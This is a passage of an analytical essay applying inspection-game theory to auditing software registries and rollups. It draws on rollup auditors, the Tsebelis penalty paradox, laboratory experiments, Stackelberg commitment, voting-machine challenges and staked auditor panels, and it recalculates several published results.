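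For twelve auditors, Mamageishvili and Felten find that each checks about 44% of the time. They put the probability of a false claim at 3.448 in a million and the probability of failure at 3.445 in a million. The second number seems to be a mistake. It equals the probability of a false claim multiplied by the 99.9% chance that somebody checks, which is the probability that an auditor catches a false claim. Multiplying instead by the chance that nobody checks, about one in a thousand, gives a failure probability of about 3.4 in a billion.

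The paper's table for the same example puts the probability of a false claim at 5.3 in a million, which would make the probability of failure about 5.3 in a billion. The difference appears to come from how much idle auditors lose when someone else catches the claim. The formula gives roughly the lower figure if they lose their full $100,000 and the higher one if they lose nothing.

The conclusion that fewer auditors are safer still holds after the correction, but the effect is far smaller. Going from one auditor to twelve multiplies the risk of failure by about four to six, whereas the printed figure implies a factor of almost 4,000.

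Such a small increase may be worth accepting to have backup. If two of the twelve auditors go offline without the developer knowing, the risk rises to about 11 in a billion on the lower estimate. If a lone auditor goes offline, every false claim succeeds, and the risk is about 900 in a billion.

### Challenging without looking

An auditor can also save the cost of a search by challenging without one. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) includes this option. The auditor first decides whether to pay for a search, which reveals the truth, and can challenge either way. A correct challenge earns the auditor half the developer's stake, and the rollup burns the other half. A mistaken challenge costs the auditor their own stake.

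When searching is free, it is an equilibrium for developers to be honest and auditors to search. Landis shows that this no longer holds when searching has a cost. In his example, both stakes equal *s*, a search costs *s*/24, and a developer who cheats successfully gains 24*s*. In the equilibrium Landis reports, the developer cheats about 30% of the time. The auditor searches 80% of the time and, when not searching, challenges blindly 80% of the time.

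Those numbers do not form an equilibrium. Landis finds them by setting the auditor's overall average payoff to zero, but an equilibrium requires every choice the auditor uses to have the same average payoff. If the developer cheats 30% of the time, a search earns about 0.11*s* on average and a blind challenge loses about 0.55*s*, so the auditor would do better to search every time.

If we solve for true indifference, the developer cheats one time in 12 and the auditor searches 24 times in 25, so undetected cheating happens once in 300 claims. These figures come from the same formulas as before, with half the deposit going to the auditor and no loss to the auditor from missed fraud. Landis's main conclusion, that universal honesty is not an equilibrium, still holds. The auditor never challenges blindly because cheating is rare and a mistaken challenge is expensive. A blind "unsafe" vote in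 a registry would be unprofitable for the same reasons.

Landis wrote in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet caused practical problems, because existing rollups had not opened the developer's role to outsiders. Some auditors may also have their own reasons to check. For example, a frequent user of a rollup has money at stake in its accuracy.

### Do harsher penalties deter anyone?

Raising the deposit reduced cheating in the rollup game, but a harsher penalty in the first small game reduced inspections and left the malicious share unchanged. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, explains why by comparing two decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the decision does not affect the weather. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, because the police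 patrol more when they expect more speeding. Tsebelis calls confusing the two the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island.

A higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police notice and patrol less, and speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis proves the same for measures that make obeying the law more rewarding. By the same logic, neither heavier fines for attackers nor bigger payments to honest developers would change the share of code in a registry that is malicious. Cheaper inspections or larger rewards for catching malicious code would reduce it.

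One reply is that the two sides' payoffs are often linked, for example when the inspector keeps the fine. In the rollup game, if the auditor receives only a share *b* of the forfeited deposit and the rollup burns the rest, the cheating rate is *c*/(*bD* + *L*). If the rollup burns the whole deposit, the rate is *c*/*L*, so the size of the deposit doesn't affect it, as Tsebelis says. If the auditor receives the whole deposit, doubling it from $1 million to $2 million cuts the cheating rate almost in half.

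If the auditor receives the whole deposit, a developer who secretly controls the auditor could post a false claim, challenge it and get the money back, delaying everyone else at no cost. Mamageishvili and Felten say this is why rollups burn part of the deposit in practice. The burned part still deters cheating in the short run, but it does not lower the equilibrium rate of cheating.

### Penalties in finite populations

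Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model players who imitate others instead of calculating their best strategy. In their simulations, 1,000 citizens choose whether to commit crimes and 100 inspectors choose whether to inspect. Each game pairs a citizen with an inspector, and a player may then copy a randomly chosen peer who did better. The larger the difference in payoff, the more likely the player is to copy.

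In infinite populations of citizens and inspectors, crime and inspection would circle the Nash equilibrium forever, and the penalty would not affect average crime over a cycle. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies in each group. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty barely exceeded the gain from crime, because eventually all the inspectors tended to inspect. Crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

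This is a weaker answer to Tsebelis than the title suggests. Players in the model only copy each other, so a strategy that disappears can never return, but a registry gets new developers every day and any of them may think of attacking. The success of large penalties also depends on how the model sets the speed of learning. It uses the same scale factor for both groups, based on the largest possible gain from switching strategies. A huge penalty for citizens therefore makes inspectors slow to change strategy, and Ishikawa and Fontanari say this slowness is why crime dies out at high penalties. It is hard to see why real inspectors would learn more slowly when offenders face larger fines.

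When inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The outcome then depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below the inspection cost divided by the reward for a catch. If it is above, inspectors become active and crime dies out, but if it is below, they stop inspecting and everyone becomes a criminal. Taken literally, this would mean that a registry with very few auditors and very little malware ends up containing only malware.

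### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Participants first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed each time. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half.

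The Nash equilibrium predicts theft half the time at either penalty, and inspection 83% of the time when the penalty is low and 20% when it is high. The table compares these predictions with the middle half of the observed rates. The penalty went up midway through the first experiment and down midway through the second.

| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
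| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis predicts, but the drop was much smaller than the theory requires, so theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. When they removed chance, the players' average behaviour returned to the Nash prediction and the penalty no longer deterred theft. Professional attackers and auditors who calculate their returns carefully may therefore behave more as the paradox predicts than these participants did.

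Auditors would also have much less to learn from. The inspectors in the laboratory caught a thief in about half of their inspections, so they quickly learned whether inspecting was worthwhile. If 1% of submissions were malicious, an auditor would read about 100 for each malicious one.

The theory also predicts that stronger rewards for inspectors will reduce crime without changing how often they inspect. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 participants in a similar game of theft and inspection. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as both the theory and common sense suggest, but they also led to more inspections. The drop in theft is encouraging for a registry, since it came from paying inspectors more for catches.

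The results of a more recent experiment conflicted even more with the idea that inspectors check less when penalties rise. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for a charity, at the risk of a fine between 100 and 1,900 points. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Depending on the version, the fine was set by the third member, by the member who chose the detection probability, or at random.

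Higher fines went with more detection when a person had set the fine, but not when the computer had drawn it at random. However, people rarely set high fines, and only four groups had a deliberate fine of 1,900 points. Unlike in Tsebelis's game, the enforcers earned no reward for catching anyone, so they must have spent on detection because they wanted to protect the charity or punish the taker. A registry cannot count on auditors who work for money to have those motives.

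People who could take the money did so less often as fines rose. They saw the fine but not the probability of detection, and on average they expected about the same probability at every fine. About a third thought a higher fine meant more detection, and almost as many thought it meant less. High fines that were set deliberately did come with more detection, but this could do little to deter people who didn't know about it.

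## Does it help to commit to an audit plan in advance?

Inspections deter only developers who know about them, so a registry might publish its inspection rate before developers decide what to submit, and then stick to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and picks the best reply. In the previous section's games, each side chose without knowing the other's choice.

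A small example from Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows what the leader can gain. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and each gets 1. A leader who commits to Down gets 2, because the follower now prefers Right. The leader can do better still by committing to a random plan. If the plan is to play Down 51% of the time, Right remains the follower's best reply and the leader averages 2.49. This works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader drew first and revealed the result, the follower would react to it, and the leader could get no more than 2.

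### Inspecting slightly more than the equilibrium rate

In the previous section's registry example, an inspection costs $50, a caught developer forfeits $500 and an undetected attack earns the developer $5,000. Suppose the registry also inspects submissions itself, keeps the forfeited deposits and loses $10,000 whenever malicious code gets through. If it doesn't commit to an audit plan in advance, the earlier formulas imply that it inspects 91% of submissions, about one submission in 210 is malicious, and the registry loses an average of $47.62 per submission.

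If the registry commits to inspecting 92% of submissions, almost exactly the same share as before, a malicious submission costs the developer $60 on average, so a rational developer submits only benign code. The registry then spends $46 per submission on inspections and loses nothing to attacks.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends work that Michael Maschler published in 1966 and shows that the same thing happens in a wide class of inspection games. The inspector commits to essentially the same rate as in the simultaneous game, and the other side obeys the rules instead of occasionally breaking them. At exactly that rate, the other side is indifferent between obeying and breaking the rules, but Maschler noted that the inspector can make obeying the better choice by inspecting slightly more.

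This works only if the inspector prefers honest developers at that rate. With the payoffs used here, that means the inspector's loss from a missed attack must exceed the attacker's gain. The auditor in Mamageishvili and Felten's rollup example falls far short of this condition, since it would lose $100,000 from a theft worth $1 billion and earn $1 million from each false claim it caught. If it could commit, this auditor would choose a rate just below the equilibrium's 99.9%. The developer would then cheat every time, the auditor would collect the deposit on nearly every claim, and about one claim in a thousand would end in theft, compared with about one in a billion in the simultaneous game.

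Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to a random plan does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. But the result covers only the leader's payoff, and users may be much worse off. The power to commit should therefore go to whoever bears the harm, which in software is probably the registry rather than an auditor who depends on bounties for income.

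### What makes a commitment credible?

Once developers believe the plan, every submission is benign and every inspection wastes $50. The registry then has a reason to quietly stop inspecting, which is the verifier's dilemma again. Announcing a plan doesn't remove this incentive. Conitzer points out that a leader who merely says "Down" in the game above would still gain by playing Up, and the follower would expect it.

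Von Stengel's remedy is a "roulette wheel" or another device that decides with a verifiable probability whether an inspection takes place. For instance, a registry could draw a random number from a public source after each submission arrives. This would prove that the registry had ordered an inspection, but not that anyone had read the code.

Reputation can also hold a leader to a plan, but *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that this works only for differences in behaviour that others can observe. Others can't tell from a "safe" vote whether the auditor read carefully, so reputation can hold auditors to the number of verdicts they publish but not to the work behind those verdicts.

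Developers also have to know the rate fairly precisely. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) stresses that the leader's advantage depends on the follower observing the commitment perfectly. In the registry example, a developer who mistakes the 92% rate for 90% expects to gain $50 from an attack. If developers could watch the registry only from outside, it would need a wider margin.

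A visible quota causes a different problem, because a developer can wait until it is used up and then attack safely. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count them. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the developer plans a single attack, with a penalty for being caught equal to the gain from success. By his formulas, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/4 in the first period and, if the inspection is still unused, 1/3 in the second and 1 in the third. The developer behaves while the inspection remains and attacks as soon as it is gone, which allows a safe attack half the time. A registry would do better to make a separate random draw for every submission, or at least to hide how much of its quota is left.

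### Many targets and a costly punishment

A registry usually has to choose what to inspect as well as how often. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation, such as a hospital checking who has opened patients' records, that can audit only one of *n* targets. It commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment for anyone it catches. Heavier punishment harms the organisation whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. The attacker sees the audit probabilities and the punishment level, then attacks the target with the best average payoff. If the organisation misses the attack, outsiders such as journalists eventually discover it, and the organisation loses more than if it had caught the attack itself.

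To find the best plan, Blocki and colleagues solve one problem per target. They assume the attacker will choose target 1, then look for the audit probabilities and punishment that serve the organisation best while keeping target 1 at least as attractive to the attacker as every other target. They repeat this for each of the *n* targets and keep the best answer.

For a fixed punishment, each of these is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. When the punishment can vary too, it multiplies the audit probabilities, and the usual fast methods no longer apply. Trying many punishment levels in turn can take far too long if the answer has to be precise. Blocki and colleagues found that, in the best plan, every other target is either exactly as attractive as the attacked one or not worth auditing. Their algorithm therefore sorts the targets, tests each possible split between these two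 groups, and reduces each case to an equation in one unknown. It gets as close as desired to the optimum. Its running time grows at most with the fifth power of the number of targets for each of the *n* problems, and so with the sixth power for the whole plan.

Suppose an attacker can target one of two skills. An undetected attack earns $1,000 on the popular skill and $500 on the obscure one, and an attack that the registry catches earns nothing. With no fine, the registry should audit the popular skill two-thirds of the time, which makes the two equally attractive to the attacker, but an attack still earns $333 on average. Deterring the attacker takes a fine of about $707, with 59% of audits going to the popular skill. If a missed attack on either skill costs the registry $3,000, it loses about $1,000 on average without a fine. The $707 fine is therefore worth imposing if such a harsh regime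 costs the registry less than that. A smaller fine would waste money because the attack would still go ahead.

Blocki and colleagues argue for publishing the plan because the organisation then does better than in any Nash equilibrium, the attacker's reaction is easier to predict, and an attacker might discover the plan by observation anyway. They compare publishing the plan to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

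### Testing a voting machine

Electronic voting has produced a dispute over whether ordinary people can follow a good random audit plan. In many systems, a device encrypts the voter's choice, and the voter can't see whether the encrypted ballot contains the right name. The Benaloh challenge lets the voter test the device. The device must first commit to an encrypted ballot, which the voter then either casts or opens to check the contents. A voter who opens the ballot must discard it and start again. Here the voter is the auditor, and whoever rigged the device is the untrusted developer.

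Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague analysed the challenge as an inspection game in 2016 and concluded that election authorities could not offer voters a sensible strategy. Jamroga (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, sets out their three claims:

- A voter who always casts in the same round is not in equilibrium, because the device can cheat in exactly that round.
- If the number of rounds is limited, there is no equilibrium at all.
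- If it is unlimited, no equilibrium has the voter casting with the same probability in every round.

Jamroga accepts the first and third claims but rejects the second, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise. Culnane and Teague had reasoned backwards from the last round, where the voter must cast and the device can therefore cheat safely. The voter should then cast one round earlier, but the device will cheat in that round instead, and so on back to the start. But a voter who always casts in that earlier round will lose the vote there. If the voter instead audits with some probability, the device cannot reliably predict when the vote will be cast.

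The equilibrium strategy is fairly simple. If there are five rounds, and the attacker gains 1 from altering a vote and loses 4 when caught, the voter should cast with a probability of about 80% in each of the first two rounds, 81% in the third and 83% in the fourth, so casting four times out of five is close enough.

However, simplicity does not guarantee a good outcome for the voter. Jamroga works through a version with at most one audit, where the voter gains 2 from a correct vote, loses 3 from an altered one and loses 1 from an audit. The voter's payoff is listed first.

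| | Device cheats in round 1 | Device waits until round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter casts in round 1** | −3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Voter audits, then casts in round 2** | −1, −4 | −4, 1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the voter casts immediately with probability 5/6 and the device cheats in round 1 with probability 3/4. The device succeeds in altering the vote two times in three. The voter's average payoff is −7/4, so the voter would do better not to vote. (Jamroga prints −7/6, but the terms in his sum add up to −7/4.)

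Jamroga argues that commitment describes the situation better than Nash equilibrium, because an attacker can use polls and machine learning to predict how often a voter audits, while the voter knows almost nothing about the attacker. If the voter commits to casting immediately slightly less often than 5/6 of the time, the device no longer gains by cheating in round 1, so it waits for round 2, and the voter's average payoff rises to almost 1. Just above 5/6, the device cheats at once and the voter's payoff drops to about −2.7. If the rate of immediate casting is anywhere between 2/3 and 5/6, the voter still comes out ahead, so auditing too often is safer than auditing too seldom.

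Jamroga recommends limiting voters to one audit because it makes the instructions easy. By his own payoffs, this limit lowers the voter's payoff considerably, because it gives the device a final round in which it can cheat safely, much like the periods after von Stengel's inspector has run out of inspections. With no limit, a voter can make cheating unprofitable in every round by committing to cast with a probability just under 80% each time. The device then never cheats, and the voter's average payoff is about 1.75. Culnane and Teague ruled out this constant-probability strategy. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since a voter facing an honest device would stop auditing, but that does not matter if the voter has committed to the strategy in advance.

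*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) uses an unlimited challenge of this kind in a new voting protocol and cites Jamroga in support. The voter chooses at random between auditing and casting, and starts again after each successful audit. If that choice is a fair coin toss, it deters any attacker who would lose more from being caught than they would gain from one altered vote. A failed audit also produces a proof that anyone can check, which makes the penalty more likely.

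Real voters may not commit to an audit plan. Jamroga cites evidence that few voters audit and even fewer do it correctly. He also acknowledges that voters are unlikely to know what an attacker stands to gain, and that his model has only one voter and one device. According to *OpenVoting* (2019), an attacker can target voters who seem unlikely to challenge the machine. A high average audit rate would not protect those voters.

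### When everyone settles on the worst equilibrium

The follower is indifferent at the threshold rate, and von Stengel assumes that the follower then chooses what the leader prefers. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the opposite. In their model, a large population of applicants report their circumstances to an agency, which pays more for some reports than for others. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each kind of report. If this commitment allows several equilibria, the applicants settle on the one worst for the agency.

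In their smallest example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. A low applicant who lies gets 2 minus four times the audit probability, while an honest one gets 1, so the threshold audit probability is 1/4. At exactly 1/4, low applicants are indifferent and may all lie, which would leave the agency with a payoff of 1/4. Slightly above it, everyone is honest and the agency gets almost 15/8. No policy is optimal, because the agency can always do better by moving the audit probability closer to the threshold, but it can get as close to 15/8 as it likes. Assuming the worst about indifferent applicants therefore barely lowers the payoff the agency can achieve.

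A similar pattern holds with more types of applicant. Applicants below some cut-off make whichever false claim pays best, and those above it tell the truth. Das and colleagues use this to find a nearly optimal policy in time that grows with the square of the number of types. The best policy does not always make everyone honest. When nearly all applicants qualify for the top payment, letting the few others lie can be cheaper than auditing enough people to stop them.

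Their results on penalties look quite different from Tsebelis's paradox. Raising the penalty never hurts the agency, because it can lower its audit rates in proportion, which saves money and leaves every applicant's incentives unchanged. In Tsebelis's game, inspectors also respond to heavier penalties by inspecting less, but the crime rate does not change. An agency that commits in advance can keep its audit rate just high enough to deter.

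Das and colleagues also considered policies that react to the overall pattern of reports. These do no better than a fixed policy as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. A tight budget is a more serious constraint. If the agency in the example can afford to audit only a quarter of applicants or fewer, everyone claiming the higher payment is an equilibrium under every policy.

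Two assumptions make these results hard to apply to code. The first is that an audit always exposes a false report. In the registry example, the registry has to inspect 91% of submissions to deter an attacker if inspections are perfect. With the best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests, which misses 7% of malicious skills, it would have to inspect about 98%. If inspections caught less than 91% of malicious code, even inspecting every submission would not deter an attacker.

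The second assumption is that there are so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern. On ClawHub, however, two publishers accounted for most of the confirmed malicious skills. Attackers on that scale could exhaust a registry's audit budget by flooding it with submissions, or shift the pattern of reports that a reactive policy responds to. Das and colleagues list finite populations and unreliable verification among the problems they leave open.

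## What if the other auditors cannot be assumed honest?

A registry that inspects code itself only has to keep to its own plan. If it instead pays outside auditors according to the consensus verdict, the outcome also depends on how those auditors expect one another to vote. SIGIL's payoff table assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. Without that assumption, the same rewards and penalties can sustain a panel whose members approve all code without reading it.

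### Two ways to agree

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an answer that people choose without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes SchellingCoin, Vitalik Buterin's voting scheme based on this idea. Token holders vote secretly on a factual question. Those in the majority then gain a fixed fraction of their holdings, and those in the minority lose the same fraction. Schuh argues that on objective questions, voters who try to guess each other's answers will settle on the true answer.

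Voting under such a rule is a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the others. Suppose five SIGIL auditors with equal reputations vote on a malicious skill. If all five read it and vote "unsafe", each earns *R*, and any one of them would lose *S* by switching to "safe". If all five vote "safe" without reading it, each also earns *R* when the vote closes, and any one of them would lose *S* by switching to "unsafe". Leaving aside audit costs and later slashing, both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A larger slash doesn't favour the honest equilibrium, because a lone truthful voter loses as much as a lone liar.

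Audit costs favour blind approval, which is an equilibrium at any malicious share. Honest auditing is an equilibrium only if that share is above *c*/(*R* + *S*), as before.

Blind approval by every auditor can also pay better than honest auditing. Honest auditors each earn *R* − *c* per submission, while blind approvers each earn *R*, less whatever they lose when someone later exposes malicious code. If 1% of submissions are malicious, *S* is 2*R* and exposure is certain, that loss averages 2% of the reward. The group then earns more by not reading whenever an inspection costs more than 2% of the reward.

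Schuh's argument is most convincing when everyone can see the truth with little effort. In a registry where about 99% of skills are benign, "safe" is at least as obvious a focal point as the truth, and an auditor can report it without opening the file.

In *Astraea*, Adler, Berryhill and colleagues (2018) anticipated this problem when designing an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with facts from outside it. They worried that voters would always answer "true", or always "false", to earn money without effort. Astraea therefore adds certifiers, who stake larger sums on propositions of their choice, and keeps separate reward pools for true and false outcomes. But it penalises certifiers whenever their combined verdict contradicts the voters', so an honest certifier loses money if the voters are answering blindly. Adler and colleagues show that an honest equilibrium exists, but not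 that players will reach it.

### How large a bribe will an auditor refuse?

With five equal auditors and three "safe" votes needed for approval, we can calculate how much an auditor's honesty depends on their opinion of the others. Suppose the code is malicious, *S* = 2*R*, and each of the other four auditors independently votes truthfully with probability *h*. Otherwise they vote "safe", whether through laziness, error or bribery. The number of truthful votes among the four, *K*, then follows the binomial distribution:

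P(*K* = *k*) = C(4, *k*) × *h*^*k* × (1 − *h*)^(4 − *k*),

where C(4, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* auditors from four: 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 as *k* goes from 0 to 4.

An auditor who votes "unsafe" matches the consensus verdict if at least two of the others do the same. An auditor who votes "safe" matches it if at most two of the others vote "unsafe". Matching the verdict instead of missing it is worth *R* + *S*, or 3*R*, so the auditor refuses any bribe smaller than

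3*R* × [P(*K* ≥ 2) − P(*K* ≤ 2)] = 3*R* × [P(*K* ≥ 3) − P(*K* ≤ 1)].

The case *K* = 2 cancels out because the auditor's own vote then decides the verdict and earns *R* either way.

At *h* = 0.8, the chance that at least three of the others are truthful is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 0.819. The chance that at most one is truthful is 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or 0.027. The difference is 0.792, so the auditor refuses bribes up to about 2.4*R*. The same steps give the other rows.

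| Chance that each other auditor is truthful (*h*) | P(*K* ≥ 3) | P(*K* ≤ 1) | Largest bribe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3*R* |
| 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.027 | 2.4*R* |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.179 | 0.9*R* |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.475 | −0.9*R* |

In the last row, an auditor who has found the malicious line expects to be 0.9*R* worse off by reporting it than by approving the skill, so nobody needs to offer a bribe.

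If the other auditors are each truthful at least 75% of the time, the auditor will refuse the largest bribe that Shen and colleagues expect, which is just under 2*R*. Below about 74%, such a bribe can succeed. A briber may also be able to lower *h* by spreading doubt about the other auditors, or by making the bribe conditional on the result of the vote.

These figures are optimistic because they assume independence. Suppose the other four auditors all rely on the same scanner, so they are either all right or all wrong. The largest bribe an auditor would refuse is then 3*R* × (2*h* − 1), which is 1.8*R* at *h* = 0.8 and 0.6*R* at *h* = 0.6.

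A larger panel makes auditors more certain of the majority they already expect. With 31 independent auditors, a simple majority rule and the same payments, the limit at *h* = 0.6 rises from 0.9*R* to about 2.2*R*. But at *h* = 0.4, the amount an auditor loses by telling the truth also rises from 0.9*R* to about 2.2*R*.

### Can later exposure rescue a lone dissenter?

SIGIL partly remedies this by slashing the approving auditors if a re-audit reverses their verdict, and giving 40% of the slashed money to those who dissented. Suppose the other four auditors approve malicious code without reading it, and the fifth knows it is malicious. Let *e* be the probability of a later reversal. Ignore the audit cost and any change in reputation, and assume that approving auditors keep their original reward and the dissenter isn't refunded for the first slash.

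As in the earlier four-to-one example, a truthful vote costs the dissenter 2*R* at once and brings in 3.2*R* if the approval is reversed. A "safe" vote earns *R* at once and loses 2*R* on reversal. The average payoffs are

- truthful vote: −2*R* + 3.2*R* × *e*
- "safe" vote: *R* − 2*R* × *e*.

The truthful vote is better if 5.2*e* > 3, so *e* must exceed about 58%.

Even at that threshold, the auditor loses about 0.15*R* on average with either vote. If abstaining is free, it is the best choice when the chance of exposure is between 50% and 62.5%. The lone dissenter can expect to make money by telling the truth only when that chance is above 62.5%.

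An auditor has less incentive to vote "unsafe" truthfully if exactly one of the other four does too. Each dissenter then receives only 1.2*R* on reversal, so the truthful vote beats the "safe" vote only if exposure is more than 94% likely. If two of the others vote "unsafe", the truthful voters win the original vote and the problem disappears.

Honesty is even harder to justify once the audit cost is included again, because an auditor must decide whether to inspect a submission before knowing whether it is malicious. If 1% of submissions are malicious and the other four auditors approve without inspecting, inspecting gains the auditor at most 2.2% of the reward, even when exposure is certain.

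The chance of exposure also depends on other auditors, because SIGIL reverses an approval only after a re-audit. If the second panel also approves blindly, the approval stands. Accord, Schuh's design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, has a similar limitation. Anyone can pay to appeal a verdict to a larger jury, with panels growing from 3 to 7, 15 and finally 31 jurors. The final ruling determines who earns money in every round, so an early dissenter can still earn money if the final ruling agrees with them. But all the jurors come from the same pool, and if most of that pool votes blindly, an appeal is unlikely to succeed.

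### What an honest majority guarantees

If most of the votes are honest, the panel reports what most of its honest members believe. Schuh distinguishes this from being right, since an honest juror votes their belief instead of taking a bribe, but that belief may be wrong. If honest jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a panel of three reaches the correct majority 65% of the time and a panel of 31 does so 87% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with well-disguised code, accuracy falls from 35% with three jurors to 13% with 31.

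The panel itself also needs an honest majority, which an honest majority in the pool doesn't ensure. Shen and colleagues report that SIGIL kept stable accuracy in simulations with up to 40% malicious auditors, as falling reputations reduced the attackers' influence. But before reputations diverge, a random panel of five drawn from 20 auditors, 8 of them malicious, has a malicious majority about 30% of the time. With 5 malicious auditors in the pool, the figure is about 7%.

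Schuh states that Accord's honest equilibrium depends on honest participants holding most of the staked money. Other designs are less careful about combining assumptions of honesty and self-interest. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider trained an AI model as agreed, assumes both that most of its verification committee is honest and that participants maximise their expected payoff. These assumptions are compatible only if honesty maximises committee members' expected payoff or if the second assumption doesn't apply to them.

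### When one honest checker is enough

Optimistic rollups need far fewer honest participants, because rejecting a false claim takes a proof instead of a vote. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that a single honest challenger can therefore protect such a system even if most participants are dishonest. The drawback is delay, since the system has to leave time for a challenge, often several days. The calculation must also give exactly the same result each time, because otherwise two honest computers may disagree.

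Under this assumption, false claims fail as long as the honest checker sees them in time and can prove the fraud. This guarantee transfers poorly to software, because an auditor can sometimes prove that a skill uploads a file to a stranger's server but often cannot prove that the developer meant harm. If the registry settles the question by another vote, the lone checker is in the same position as SIGIL's dissenter.

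Payments alone may not produce even one reliable checker. In *Games in Public Announcement*, Liu and Zeng (2025) study a rollup in which every validator is rational. In equilibrium, none of them checks every claim and some never check, so the developer still cheats some of the time. If even one validator always checked, a rational developer would never cheat.

A checker also has to pay attention. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with tokens on proposals, which often include code. That code can take control of the group's money when it runs. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines ten attacks on DAOs by people who had acquired voting tokens. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. Yuan Finance also had someone who could veto proposals, but that person did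 not use the veto and the attack succeeded.

A small amount of known honesty can sometimes make truthful voting the only equilibrium. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) proves this for a system in which reporters dispute an answer over several rounds, staking money each time. The proof requires everyone to know that at least one token holder has never backed a false answer. It also requires a suitable rate of return for successful disputes, and an expectation that people will be honest if a dispute ends in a fork, which splits the system into rival versions. The proof therefore relies heavily on assuming honest behaviour at the final stage.

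### Mixing honest, rational and malicious players

BAR (Byzantine, altruistic and rational) models, which date from 2005, include all three kinds of auditor at once. Altruistic players are the honest ones, and Byzantine players can be faulty or malicious.

*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) adapts the Nash equilibrium to this mixture. In a BAR-Nash equilibrium, each rational player chooses the strategy with the best payoff under the worst possible Byzantine behaviour, taking the other players' strategies as given. Every finite game has such an equilibrium if players can randomise. An equilibrium is called globally stable if it holds for all numbers of Byzantine and rational players up to some limits, so the designer doesn't have to know exactly how many there are of each.

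This guarantees only that no rational player gains by deviating alone. The older BAR-strong equilibrium also rules out profitable deviations by groups and protects honest players from harm by Byzantine ones, but it rarely exists.

Reynouard and colleagues apply their concept to blockchains in which validators endorse each new block of transactions. If enough of them endorse a block, it joins the chain and each endorser earns *R*. If an invalid block joins the chain, everyone suffers a large loss. Checking a block costs *c*.

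If almost all validators are honest, they will pass valid blocks and reject invalid ones whatever a single rational validator does. That validator therefore does better to endorse blocks without checking them and save *c*.

In the basic protocol, checking is an equilibrium only if the Byzantine validators are exactly one vote short of the number needed to approve an invalid block. Each rational validator's vote then matters, so checking is worthwhile, but the chain fails if there is one more Byzantine validator.

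A fine for endorsing invalid blocks makes checking an equilibrium for a wider range of mixtures of rational and Byzantine validators, but not when Byzantine validators are very rare. Their share must be at least the cost of a check, *c*, divided by the fine. If the fine is 100 times *c*, at least 1% of validators must be Byzantine. Adding deliberately invalid blocks, a form of planted flaw, removes this minimum. Checking is then globally stable as long as there are too few Byzantine validators to stop valid blocks from being accepted. However, another equilibrium, in which rational validators neither check nor endorse anything, remains over much of the range.

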